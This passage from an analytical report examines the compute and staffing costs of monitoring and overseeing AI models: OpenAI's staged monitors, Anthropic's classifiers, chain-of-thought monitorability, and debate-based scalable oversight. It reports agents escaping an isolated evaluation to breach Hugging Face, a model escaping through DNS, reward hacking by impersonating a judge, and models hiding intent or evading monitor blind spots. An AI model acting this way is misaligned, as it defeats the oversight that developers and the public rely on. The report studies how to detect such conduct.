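The overhead also delays a developer, by the same formula as before. If each year the developer's power supply doubles and its chips become 40 per cent more efficient, its compute grows 2.8-fold a year. A monitor with a 20 per cent overhead then delays it by about 2 months if the monitor runs on new chips, or 5 months if it runs on three-year-old ones. Without new power, the developer can increase its compute only by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. Even if replacement raised the efficiency of all its chips by 40 per cent a year, the delays would be 6.5 and 16 months.

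A developer short of power has good reason to unplug its old chips and use the electricity for new ones. The old chips could still run monitors at a site with spare power, if the monitors can work at a distance from the models they watch.

### Which controls can run at another site

A monitor that reviews sessions after they end can run almost anywhere, because transcripts are small and a delay of a fraction of a second does not matter. At about 4 bytes per token, a long transcript of 128,000 tokens takes half a megabyte, so an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry about 2,400 of them every second. The monitor can also run when power is cheap or spare. If a utility cuts the supply for a few hours, the monitor can review the backlog afterwards, though any misconduct in it goes unnoticed for longer.

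An agent that must pass a check before acting has to wait for the result to travel back over the network. According to Epoch AI, light in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, and the delay on an ordinary internet connection is 100 milliseconds (ms). The table applies these figures to a session with 200 actions, each waiting for one check. It counts only network time and assumes that the internet delay applies in each direction.

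| Where the monitor runs | Round trip | Added to the session |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km away, dedicated fibre | 1 ms | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,000 km away, dedicated fibre | 10 ms | 2 seconds |
| 4,800 km away, dedicated fibre | 48 ms | 10 seconds |
| Over the ordinary internet | 200 ms | 40 seconds |

These waits are tolerable for many agents. In the inference example from the first section, a model took about 920 ms to write 1,000 tokens, so a 48 ms round trip before each action would add roughly 5 per cent. Reliability is the harder problem. If the link to the monitor fails or the monitor's site loses power, the developer must either halt its agents or let them act unchecked. These checks should therefore run at the agent's own site, or at a nearby one with an equally reliable power supply.

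Distance rules out some designs. If a monitor had to approve every token before the model wrote the next, the round trip would have to take less than about 0.9 ms just to avoid doubling the writing time. The monitor would have to be within about 90 km of the model, even if checking took no time.

Activation classifiers need far more data than text monitors. If a model has 60 layers and each produces 7,000 2-byte numbers per token, one token's internal state takes up 840 kilobytes, more than the text of the whole 128,000-token transcript. A rack serving 100 users at the speed above would produce about 730 gigabits of this data per second, enough to fill 73 business connections. Even a classifier that reads a single layer would need 12 gigabits per second. Dedicated fibre could carry that much, but the classifier uses so little compute that the developer would gain nothing by running it elsewhere.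 It should run beside the model and send out only its scores.

Researchers who want to study a model's internal state in more depth can do so at another site if they have a copy of the weights. They run the recorded text through the copy to recreate the state on their own chips. The 500 GB of weights in the earlier example would take about seven minutes to send over a business connection. The developer pays for the extra computation and has another copy to protect from theft. Tests before release can also run at another site, since they need a copy of the model but no live link to its users.

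If the power shortage pushes developers towards many smaller sites, live checks will need more hardware. A developer that ran agents at all 23 sites in Epoch AI's example and monitored each site locally would need at least 23 copies of the monitor, each with its own memory.

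## Monitoring models while they run

OpenAI has published an estimate of its monitoring costs and a fairly detailed account of how its monitors work. The company expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### How OpenAI's monitors work

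Before the attack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on frontier RL training and internal use of frontier models, which it considered its riskiest work. The evaluation in which the attack began had no monitor for misaligned behaviour switched on, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the company's new monitoring system. Activation classifiers, or probes, score the model's internal state at every token it produces. If the scores look suspicious, the system passes the activity to automated investigators, which use more compute as a case is escalated. They check the agent's tool use, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the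 monitors detecting suspicious activity.

If an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish in that time that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the monitors first detected it. At the theoretical writing speed in the first section's example, it could write almost 4 million tokens in that hour.

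OpenAI required this monitoring in all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it decided that Astra, then unreleased, might have critical cyber capabilities, and it extended the requirement to all inference in which Astra uses tools.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up post, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, which set out four layers. The table draws on Diario TI and on NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

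| Layer | What runs | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Probes | Internal state, with thresholds set low to miss as little as possible |
| 1 | Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | Investigative agent | The agent's full history; it can also run code to test evidence |
| 3 | Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The transcript alongside network logs and other records |

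In the October design, unlike the August one, frontier RL runs and the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. NDTV Profit attributes this change to the probes' sensitivity. The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. For other traffic, a random 5 per cent of what the probes let through also goes to the reviewer.

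OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring. For models at least as capable as Astra, it now monitors every RL run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model runs with tools. It also monitors most work by models it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from July. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result, according to Diario TI. OpenAI also knew what the attack looked like when it improved the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch unfamiliar ones. A real case in September is more persuasive. A model in training used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to reach the live internet.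 The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

The monitoring overhead that OpenAI reported in August was roughly 20 per cent, but it varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers because it arises in internal research. The percentage applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, and a reinforcement learning run also uses compute to update the model's weights. If generating attempts took two-thirds of a run's compute, a 20 per cent overhead on that part would add about 13 per cent to the run's total compute.

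OpenAI did not say in August how the 20 per cent divides between the stages, how much activity each stage passes on, or how often the monitors raise false alarms.

### What staged monitoring costs

The overhead of a staged system depends on what each stage costs and how much it passes on. Let c1, c2 and c3 be the compute that the probes, the reviewer and the investigators use, each as a fraction of the compute that produced the activity they examine. The probes see everything, so they add c1. They pass a share p1 to the reviewer, which adds p1c2. The reviewer passes on a share p2 of what it reads, and the investigators add p1p2c3:

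h = c1 + p1c2 + p1p2c3

The shares refer to compute, so one long session counts for more than several short ones.

Suppose the probes add 0.1 per cent to compute and flag 10 per cent of activity. The reviewer receives that activity and a random 5 per cent of the rest, so p1 is 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 14.5 per cent. The reviewer has a fifth as many parameters as the agent and reads each text once, so c2 is 20 per cent. It sends 2 per cent of what it reads to investigators that use five times as much compute as the original activity. The overhead is then 0.1 + 2.9 + 1.45, or about 4.5 per cent. All these inputs are illustrative.

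| Design | Activity reaching the reviewer | Activity reaching the investigators | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 14.5% | 0.29% | 4.5% |
| Reviewer passes on twice as much | 14.5% | 0.58% | 5.9% |
| Probes flag 30%, same cases investigated | 33.5% | 0.29% | 8.3% |
| No probes, same cases investigated | 100% | 0.29% | 21.5% |

In this example, removing the probes makes monitoring use almost five times as much compute. The last row resembles OpenAI's October treatment of frontier RL runs, and its overhead is close to the company's 20 per cent. Many other combinations would give the same total, so the match is weak evidence of how OpenAI uses its compute.

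The example also assumes that the reviewer reads each text only once. A reviewer that checks an agent after every turn may have to reread the earlier turns to understand the latest one. Over n turns of equal length, it would read (n + 1)/2 times as much text as the agent produced. For 20 turns that is 10.5 times, which would raise c2 from 20 to 210 per cent. The developer can avoid this by keeping the reviewer's key-value cache between turns, but the cache then occupies scarce memory for the whole session. In the earlier example, the cache for a long transcript takes up about 4.5 GB.

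Staging saves compute but catches somewhat fewer real cases, because a case reaches a person only if every earlier stage flags it. If the probes, the reviewer and the investigators each recognise 90 per cent of the real cases that reach them, the whole system catches 73 per cent.

The random sample partly makes up for blind spots in the probes. OpenAI sends the extra 5 per cent because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In the example, the sample raises the overhead from 3.1 per cent to about 4.5 per cent. If the probes always miss a certain kind of misconduct, the reviewer has a 51 per cent chance of seeing at least one case after 14 have occurred, and 90 per cent after 45. The sample is therefore useful against repeated misconduct, but it has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single disastrous act.

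### Probes compared with text monitors

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four kinds of probe with two monitors that read text. The probes read one layer of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and scored its responses as safe or harmful.

Each probe multiplies the numbers in the model's internal state by learned weights and adds the results. The compute it needs depends on H, how many numbers that state holds per token, and L, the length of the text in tokens. A text monitor with P parameters has to process the whole text itself. The table applies the paper's formulas to a 1,000-token text, with H = 5,120 and P = 4 billion, and compares the results with the 6.4e13 FLOP that the 32-billion-parameter model needs to write that text.

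| Monitor | Formula (FLOP) | Cost (FLOP) | Share of writing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 2H | 1.0e4 | Under 0.000001% |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | LH + 2H | 5.1e6 | 0.000008% |
| Rolling probe | 2LH + 2L | 1.0e7 | 0.000016% |
| Attention probe | 4LH + 5L | 2.0e7 | 0.00003% |
| Text monitor | 2PL | 8.0e12 | 12.5% |

The rolling probe scores each token, averages the scores over 16 tokens at a time and keeps the highest average. Dividing the text monitor's formula by the rolling probe's gives P/(H + 1), or about 780,000. Guan and colleagues used the text lengths they measured and found that the text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much calculation as the rolling probe.

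Qwen3Guard, the 4-billion-parameter text monitor, was somewhat more accurate than the probes. It had a 99.6 per cent chance of ranking a random harmful response above a random safe one, against 98.2 per cent for the best probe. The difference was larger with alarm thresholds meant to flag 5 per cent of safe responses. At these thresholds, the averaging probe caught 98.6 per cent of harmful responses but flagged 19 per cent of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 96.8 per cent and flagged 5.6 per cent.

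A false-alarm rate of 19 per cent would be too high if each alarm blocked a customer's request or required an engineer to respond, but it is acceptable in a first stage that only selects traffic for a second check. If almost all traffic is safe and Qwen3Guard runs only on what the averaging probe flags, the overhead is about 2.4 per cent (0.19 × 12.5), compared with 12.5 per cent if it runs on everything.

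The advantage disappears if the probe cannot use internal states that the model has already computed. The researchers also tested the probes on text from smaller models, which they had to run through the 32-billion-parameter model to obtain its internal states. That takes eight times as much computation as running Qwen3Guard and, for text from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 21 times as much as generating the text. Accuracy also fell. On text from a small reasoning model, the rolling probe ranked the harmful response higher 89 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a text monitor that the researchers had trained for the task. Probes therefore save computation for a developer monitoring its own models, but not for an outside company that sees only the models' text.

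These results come from harmful answers to chat requests, and the attackers did not adapt to the monitors. An agent that quietly exceeds its permissions may leave a weaker signal, and developers have few real examples of this behavior to train a probe on.

### How Anthropic cut the cost of its classifiers

Anthropic's safeguards against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help, also moved from text monitors to probes. Its January 2025 Constitutional Classifiers were separate models that screened users' requests and Claude's answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological and other weapons. Anthropic reported that they increased inference compute by 23.7 per cent.

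In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, Constitutional Classifiers++. Its main classifier judges each answer together with the request, which catches attacks that look harmless in separate pieces. Running this classifier on every exchange would have increased the system's compute use, so Anthropic added a probe that needs little compute to screen exchanges first and pass on only the suspicious ones. The company reported a fortyfold reduction in compute compared with running the new classifier on everything, and a compute overhead of about 1 per cent.

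OpenAI's 20 per cent is higher than this, but its monitors have a different task. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content, and most of the traffic they check has nothing to do with weapons, so they can clear nearly all of it immediately. OpenAI's monitors look for any unauthorised action by agents whose ordinary work includes running code and testing security. Many more sessions look suspicious at first, and an investigator has to read a long record to resolve each one. The overhead of monitoring agents may still fall as probes improve, although OpenAI's decision to let its most sensitive traffic bypass them suggests that probes are not yet good enough to replace the reviewer for that traffic.

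### Delay

A probe that takes almost no computation can still slow a model down noticeably. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks each token before the user sees it. For every token, it chooses four of the model's layers to read, then updates a running estimate of risk. The detector has 15.6 million parameters, about 0.2 per cent of the 8 billion in the model it protects.

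Wei and colleagues timed the detector on an Nvidia A800, with one request at a time. Writing 1,024 tokens took 19.3 seconds without the detector and 21.7 seconds with it, a delay of 12 per cent, or 2.3 milliseconds per token. The detector delayed the first token by 24 milliseconds. The overall delay is much larger than one would expect from the detector's parameter count because the model waits while the detector copies out internal states, does many small calculations in sequence and reports a decision. The researchers did not run the detector and the model in parallel or use standard tools for speeding up such code, so a production version would probably be faster.

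A developer can avoid this delay by checking an agent only when it is about to act. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model with 4 billion parameters to judge each tool call, such as sending a message or changing a file, before the agent carries it out. On two benchmarks in which attackers hid instructions in the material the agent read, the guard cut the attacks' average success rate by 77 per cent and lowered the agent's score on legitimate work by 2.8 points. On a third benchmark, which tests whether agents obey harmful requests, the guard cut the malicious score from 22.8 to 3.4. It also reduced completion of harmless tasks from 71 to 53 per cent, and at that rate lost work would be the main drawback of monitoring.

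OpenAI's first monitor for coding agents avoided delays by reviewing sessions after they ended, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). By then, an agent may already have done damage. IT Brief Australia reports that faster checks could eventually let OpenAI stop actions before they happen.

### Human review of alerts

That coding-agent monitor also provides the best public figures on how much work monitoring creates for people. In its first five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI staff had deliberately provoked misconduct as a test, and none raised an alert of the highest severity. The monitor also flagged every session that employees had reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so it is weak evidence that the monitor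 catches well-hidden misconduct.

If the monitor covered 30 million sessions, it sent about one in 30,000 to people for review, or seven a day. A small team can handle that, but a slightly less selective monitor would require a much larger team.

Suppose there are 200,000 sessions a day, one in a million involves serious misconduct, and the monitor catches 90 per cent of those. A reviewer needs half an hour per alert and can clear 16 a day.

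| Share of harmless sessions flagged | False alarms a day | Reviewers needed | Alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 125 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 13 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 2 | 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12 |

Serious cases are so rare that, even with a monitor that is right about 99 per cent of harmless sessions, a reviewer would spend almost three years clearing false alarms for each genuine one. People who see only false alarms also tend to stop looking closely. The developer can raise the threshold for an alert, which means missing more real cases, or add another automated stage, which uses more compute. OpenAI's investigative agents use compute to save reviewers' time.

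False alarms become harder to manage as usage grows. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed worldwide grew tenfold a year. If a developer's sessions grew at that rate, the developer would have to cut its false-alarm rate by 90% each year to keep its review team the same size.

Under OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts, a shortage of reviewers also wastes compute, because staff who cannot clear an alarm within 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. If a run on 50,000 chips then sits idle for two hours while they investigate, the developer loses 100,000 chip-hours. The rule is still sensible, since the alternative is to let a possible attack continue.

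### Efficient models that are harder to read

Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This reasoning can reveal a plan before the model carries it out. It also takes compute to produce, so a developer can save money by having its models write less of it.

In December 2025 OpenAI researchers tested how well a monitor could infer facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, and get similar ability with better monitoring. The smaller model needed more compute overall, because its extra tokens used more compute than its size saved. The researchers called this extra compute the monitorability tax.

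The tax also increases the compute the monitor needs. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters solves a task in 1,000 tokens, while one with 100 billion needs 8,000. The small model uses a quarter of the compute per token but writes eight times as many tokens, so it uses twice as much compute in total. If a monitor with 20 billion parameters reads every token once, it adds 5 per cent to the large model's compute and 20 per cent to the small one's. With monitoring included, the small model uses about 2.3 times as much compute as the large one. These figures are invented, and a smaller gap in token use would give a smaller tax.

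Developers can also design models that do more of their reasoning inside the network instead of in text. A model normally runs through all its layers for each token it writes. If a new architecture lets it do more reasoning before each token, it can reach the same answer with less text. This makes the model cheaper to run but leaves a monitor with less to read.

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique of this kind in Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, objected in *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) that the technique might make monitoring difficult or impossible. He pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, better monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face incident. He also cited a 2025 paper in which researchers from across the field called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity for safety.

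Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already said in August that a model's reasoning does not always reflect its motives accurately, and that the company was aware of the risk. Four days after Marcus's post, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. His most informative response to the concern is OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study he co-wrote in November.

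The study used two indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. One is how well it can reason without writing anything down, which could let it plan misconduct out of sight. The other is how well it can control what it writes in its chain of thought, which would help it mislead a monitor. Some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, as did better pre-training, which makes a model better at predicting text. RL and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, though it called both measures imperfect.

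Marcus is therefore right that architecture matters. But the study implies that keeping the old architecture would only slow the decline, because ordinary progress in pre-training has a similar effect. Researchers need to measure how much Astra's design adds to the decline, ideally by comparing Astra with a conventional model of equal ability.

As written reasoning becomes less reliable, monitors will have to rely more on actions and internal states. Probes still work when a model writes nothing. So do more elaborate methods such as sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into features researchers can interpret. However, researchers often train probes on examples of misconduct that they labelled using written reasoning. Monitors can see an agent's actions whatever the model's architecture, but they can detect a plan from those actions only once the agent has started to carry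 it out.

Training can also make the chain of thought less reliable for monitoring. OpenAI found in 2025 that if training penalises the reasoning a monitor flags, the model may learn to hide its intent and keep misbehaving. A developer that wants to keep using the monitor must therefore avoid penalising flagged reasoning in training, even though this is one of the easiest ways to act on the monitor's alerts.

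### Spending heavily on a few critical actions

Developers can also save computing power and reviewers' time by reserving the most demanding checks for the few actions that could do serious harm. Most of what a coding agent does is routine, such as reading files and running tests. Checks matter far more when it changes access rights, sends data outside the company or starts a large training run. The argument is that if these critical actions are rare, a developer has enough computing power and staff to use several monitors and a human reviewer for each of them.

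The arithmetic is attractive. Let q be the share of an agent's compute that goes on critical actions, k the cost of a thorough check relative to the action, and s the cost of finding those actions:

h = s + qk

If one action in 1,000 is critical and a thorough check takes 50 times as much computing power as the action, the checks add 5 per cent to the total computing power needed. But if the developer has to check one action in 50 to be reasonably sure of including everything dangerous, they add 100 per cent.

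The argument assumes that someone can recognise a critical action before it happens, and OpenAI's experience in July casts doubt on that. The company had followed a version of this strategy, concentrating its monitors on the workloads it thought most dangerous, and the attack began in one it had left out. The agents' individual steps would also have been hard to recognise as critical in advance. They coordinated through a makeshift message board inside Artifactory, a tool that programmers use to store software packages. In September the model in training got out through DNS queries, which computers send constantly for ordinary reasons.

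Guard models are not yet accurate enough to decide alone which actions need closer checking. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, StepGuard classified 96 per cent of individual actions correctly on one benchmark and 74 per cent on another. An agent could also spread harm over many small steps, none of which looks critical by itself, or learn which actions attract scrutiny and avoid them. Random checks on supposedly routine actions would help to reveal this, and the developer can control the cost by choosing how many to run.

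The argument is much stronger when the developer controls which actions can do harm. If an agent can reach the internet only through one gateway and has no permission to change certain files, the developer can run the compute-intensive check at the gateway instead of having to recognise a dangerous request among millions of routine ones. The September escape shows that such barriers can have gaps, so the developer still needs some monitoring of everything else, but this can use little compute.

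OpenAI has moved in this direction by isolating risky workloads from the internet and from each other, so that one compromised system should not be enough for an agent to escape. It says the work took substantial engineering and caused great cost and delays to frontier research. Such barriers save inference compute but take engineers' time, and research that depends on them has to wait until they are built.

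## Using more computation to supervise stronger models

Monitors look for misconduct that a supervisor would recognise. When a model's work is very difficult, a supervisor may be unable to tell whether it is correct, and there may also be too much of it to check. If an expert needs two minutes to check each step of a 1,000-step analysis, the whole analysis takes about 33 hours. In scalable oversight, the developer uses extra compute to run other models that search the analysis for flaws, so the expert judges only the steps in dispute.

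### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method, debate, in 2018. One model answers a question, a second model (often a copy of the first) argues that the answer is wrong, and a less capable judge decides which is right. In training, the judge's verdict sets the reward, and one model gains what the other loses. The second model therefore gains by exposing a real flaw, and the first risks losing whenever it gives a wrong answer.

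*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. A critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, a call to a code library. The model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then has to check only a version number, without having to understand the rest of the program.

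### How much work a debate takes

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) calculates how the work required for a debate grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which depend on human judgement, such as whether a medical study has a clear flaw. The first debater writes out every step, the critic either accepts the argument or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters' work grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. An honest debater can win within these limits even against an opponent with unlimited compute.

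For the result to hold, people must be able to check the full written argument, given enough time, and the debaters must be able to predict how a person would judge each step.

Real people also disagree with each other. In a second version of the protocol, the first debater estimates how likely people are to agree with a step, and the judge polls human raters if the critic objects. The debaters do O(K²T log T) work and the raters make O(K²) judgements, where K measures how much a small shift in the raters' answers can change the final result. This saves human effort only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 for a task of a million steps.

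A constant number of judgements can still be large. The published protocol polls 192d² log 100 ratings, where d is 150K. If K is 1, that is about 20 million ratings of a single disputed step, because the poll has to detect an error of one part in 600. These constants serve a mathematical proof, and a practical version would use a rougher poll with a weaker guarantee.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of a debate about a computation of s elementary logic operations. A judge could settle a dispute over a billion operations by reading 33 bits: 30 to locate the disputed operation, and three for its output and two inputs. The first debater still has to write out all billion results, so this saves the judge's time but no compute.

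To avoid writing everything out, the debaters can split a claim into parts, choose one part to dispute, and repeat the process on that part. But a dishonest debater can hide a flaw where nobody can find it. Suppose the debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. A quick test shows the critic that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. To identify the false claim, the critic would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure because nobody can do that efficiently.

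In prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, the critic, or estimator, gives a probability that each part of an argument is true, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. The first debater, or prover, picks a part whose probability it disputes as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A person judges one small claim in the last round. If a flaw is hidden somewhere among q parts, the estimator can give each part a 1/q chance of being false, and the prover gains little by disputing any one of them.

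One such debate takes O(q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η²) calls to the model, where q is the number of parts produced by each split, n the length of the question, d the number of rounds of splitting and η the tolerated error. The factor q·2^(3q) is 128 when q is 2 and about 164,000 when q is 5, so each split must produce only a few parts.

The argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts cannot overturn the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ, which is lower for more stable arguments. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has a ρ of 4 if two-thirds of them do. η has to shrink in proportion to 1/ρ^(d+1) to guarantee correct answers, so the computation needed grows with ρ^(2(d+1)). With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that factor alone is about 17 million.

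| Method | Work by the debaters | Human judgements | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate, consistent judges | O(T log T) | Constant | People could check the full argument; debaters can predict human judgement |
| Doubly-efficient debate, judges who vary | O(K²T log T) | O(K²) | As above, with K well below √T |
| Prover-estimator debate | O(q·2^(3q)·n·d³/η²) | One per debate | Argument is very stable; prover knows the answer to every part |

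Prover-estimator debate therefore takes less compute than writing everything out only when arguments are very stable. If no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects even a correct answer, which is safer than accepting a wrong one but wastes good work. The formula applies to an estimator designed for a proof, but a trained model might produce good enough probabilities with far less compute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes replacing the two debaters with a single model that proves its answer to the judge, which could remove the compute used by the critic.

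### Debate in experiments

Researchers usually test debate by having a weaker model judge arguments about problems with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, comparing debate with a format in which one model defends its own answer without a critic. In three pairs, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It made no difference in the other two.

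Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This rule is plausible but not established, since it rests on only five pairs. A developer can test for both conditions before committing computation to debates.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, and leaving them out saves a lot of compute. Suppose a model uses 11,000 tokens to solve a problem, including a 1,000-token solution that others can see. A critic of the same size uses 5,000 tokens to read and criticise the solution. A judge a tenth of that size uses 2,000 tokens, which take as much compute as 200 of the larger model's. Together, the critic and judge add 5,200/11,000, or 47 per cent, to the compute used. Four contributions of the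 critic's length would raise this to more than 180 per cent. These token counts are invented, but they suggest that even one critique can add more compute than OpenAI's 20 per cent for monitoring. A developer could limit the extra compute by requesting critiques only for work that an earlier stage of monitoring flags.

Google DeepMind has tested debate during training, with the judge acting as the reward model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When trained without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

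With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6, and it stayed near its peak. Training against the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without the correct answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

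Debate also made training slower. Half of each batch trained the critic, and the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, so each step changed the model less. If progress per step fell in proportion to both changes, training would take eight times as many steps. The real factor is probably lower, since halving a batch usually reduces progress per step by less than half. The solver and critic shared one set of weights, and separate weights would have doubled the memory needed.

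The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Adding a rebuttal from the solver brought accuracy almost back to the level the normal judge reached with one critique. This is the best evidence here that extra compute for the debaters can make up for a less capable judge. With the normal judge, the rebuttal gave no advantage, as in Elasky's experiments.

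The critic can fool the judge too. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at great length, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. It also invented quotations from the solution when arguing before the weakened judge. A subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit that keeps training stable may also prevent the critic from exposing some real flaws.

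A developer that replaces human judges with models to save time may also lose some of the benefit of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about scientific and technological discoveries improved human judgements but had mixed effects on models. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent. One change narrowly meets the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other narrowly misses it, so neither is strong evidence alone.

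Very weak judges may do better when the two models cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a method in which the models worked through their differences step by step and presented what they agreed on. The weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3 per cent worse. Relying on a weaker judge in this way is risky, because two models that cooperate could agree on a falsehood.

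### How the gap in ability affects oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as the model it oversees becomes more capable. They used Elo ratings, which predict the result of a chess game from the difference between the players' ratings. If the overseer's rating in a game is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

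p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer wins 50 per cent of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, and 9 per cent of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. Each model has one rating as overseer and another as opponent, and both depend on its general ability. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. In the researchers' model, a player's rating in a game stays flat until the player is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, then levels off when more ability no longer helps.

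They also modelled a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so if two steps each have an 80 per cent chance of success, the chain succeeds 64 per cent of the time. The table gives the estimated success rate for a total gap of 400 points in general ability, with the best number of steps.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success rate |
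|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The general ratings of the models tested ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the results for a 400-point gap extrapolate well beyond the data. The adversaries were models prompted to play that role, and a model trained to deceive might behave differently.

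The slopes of the lines are more useful to a developer short of compute. If it uses a smaller overseer whose general rating is 100 points lower, and the overseer's rating in the game also falls by 100 points, a 50 per cent chance of success drops to 36 per cent. If the rating in the game falls by 200 points, the chance drops to 24 per cent. If the overseer's line is flat, the smaller model does as well as the larger one.

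In Backdoor Code, the overseer's performance barely improved with general ability, while its opponent's improved sharply. A developer would therefore gain little from using a larger overseer there. The opponent improved mostly because more capable models were better at coding and more often wrote backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. In debate, the judge's performance improved with general ability while the debaters' stayed about the same, so a more capable judge would be worth paying for.

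Oversight in several steps also uses more compute, since each overseer needs memory and processing time. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches the gap in general ability, measured in points, times ln(10)/400. This gives between two and three steps for a gap of 400 points, and between eight and nine for 1,500. A developer that keeps its older models can use them as the intermediate overseers, if it has reason to trust them.

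### Letting a model reason for longer

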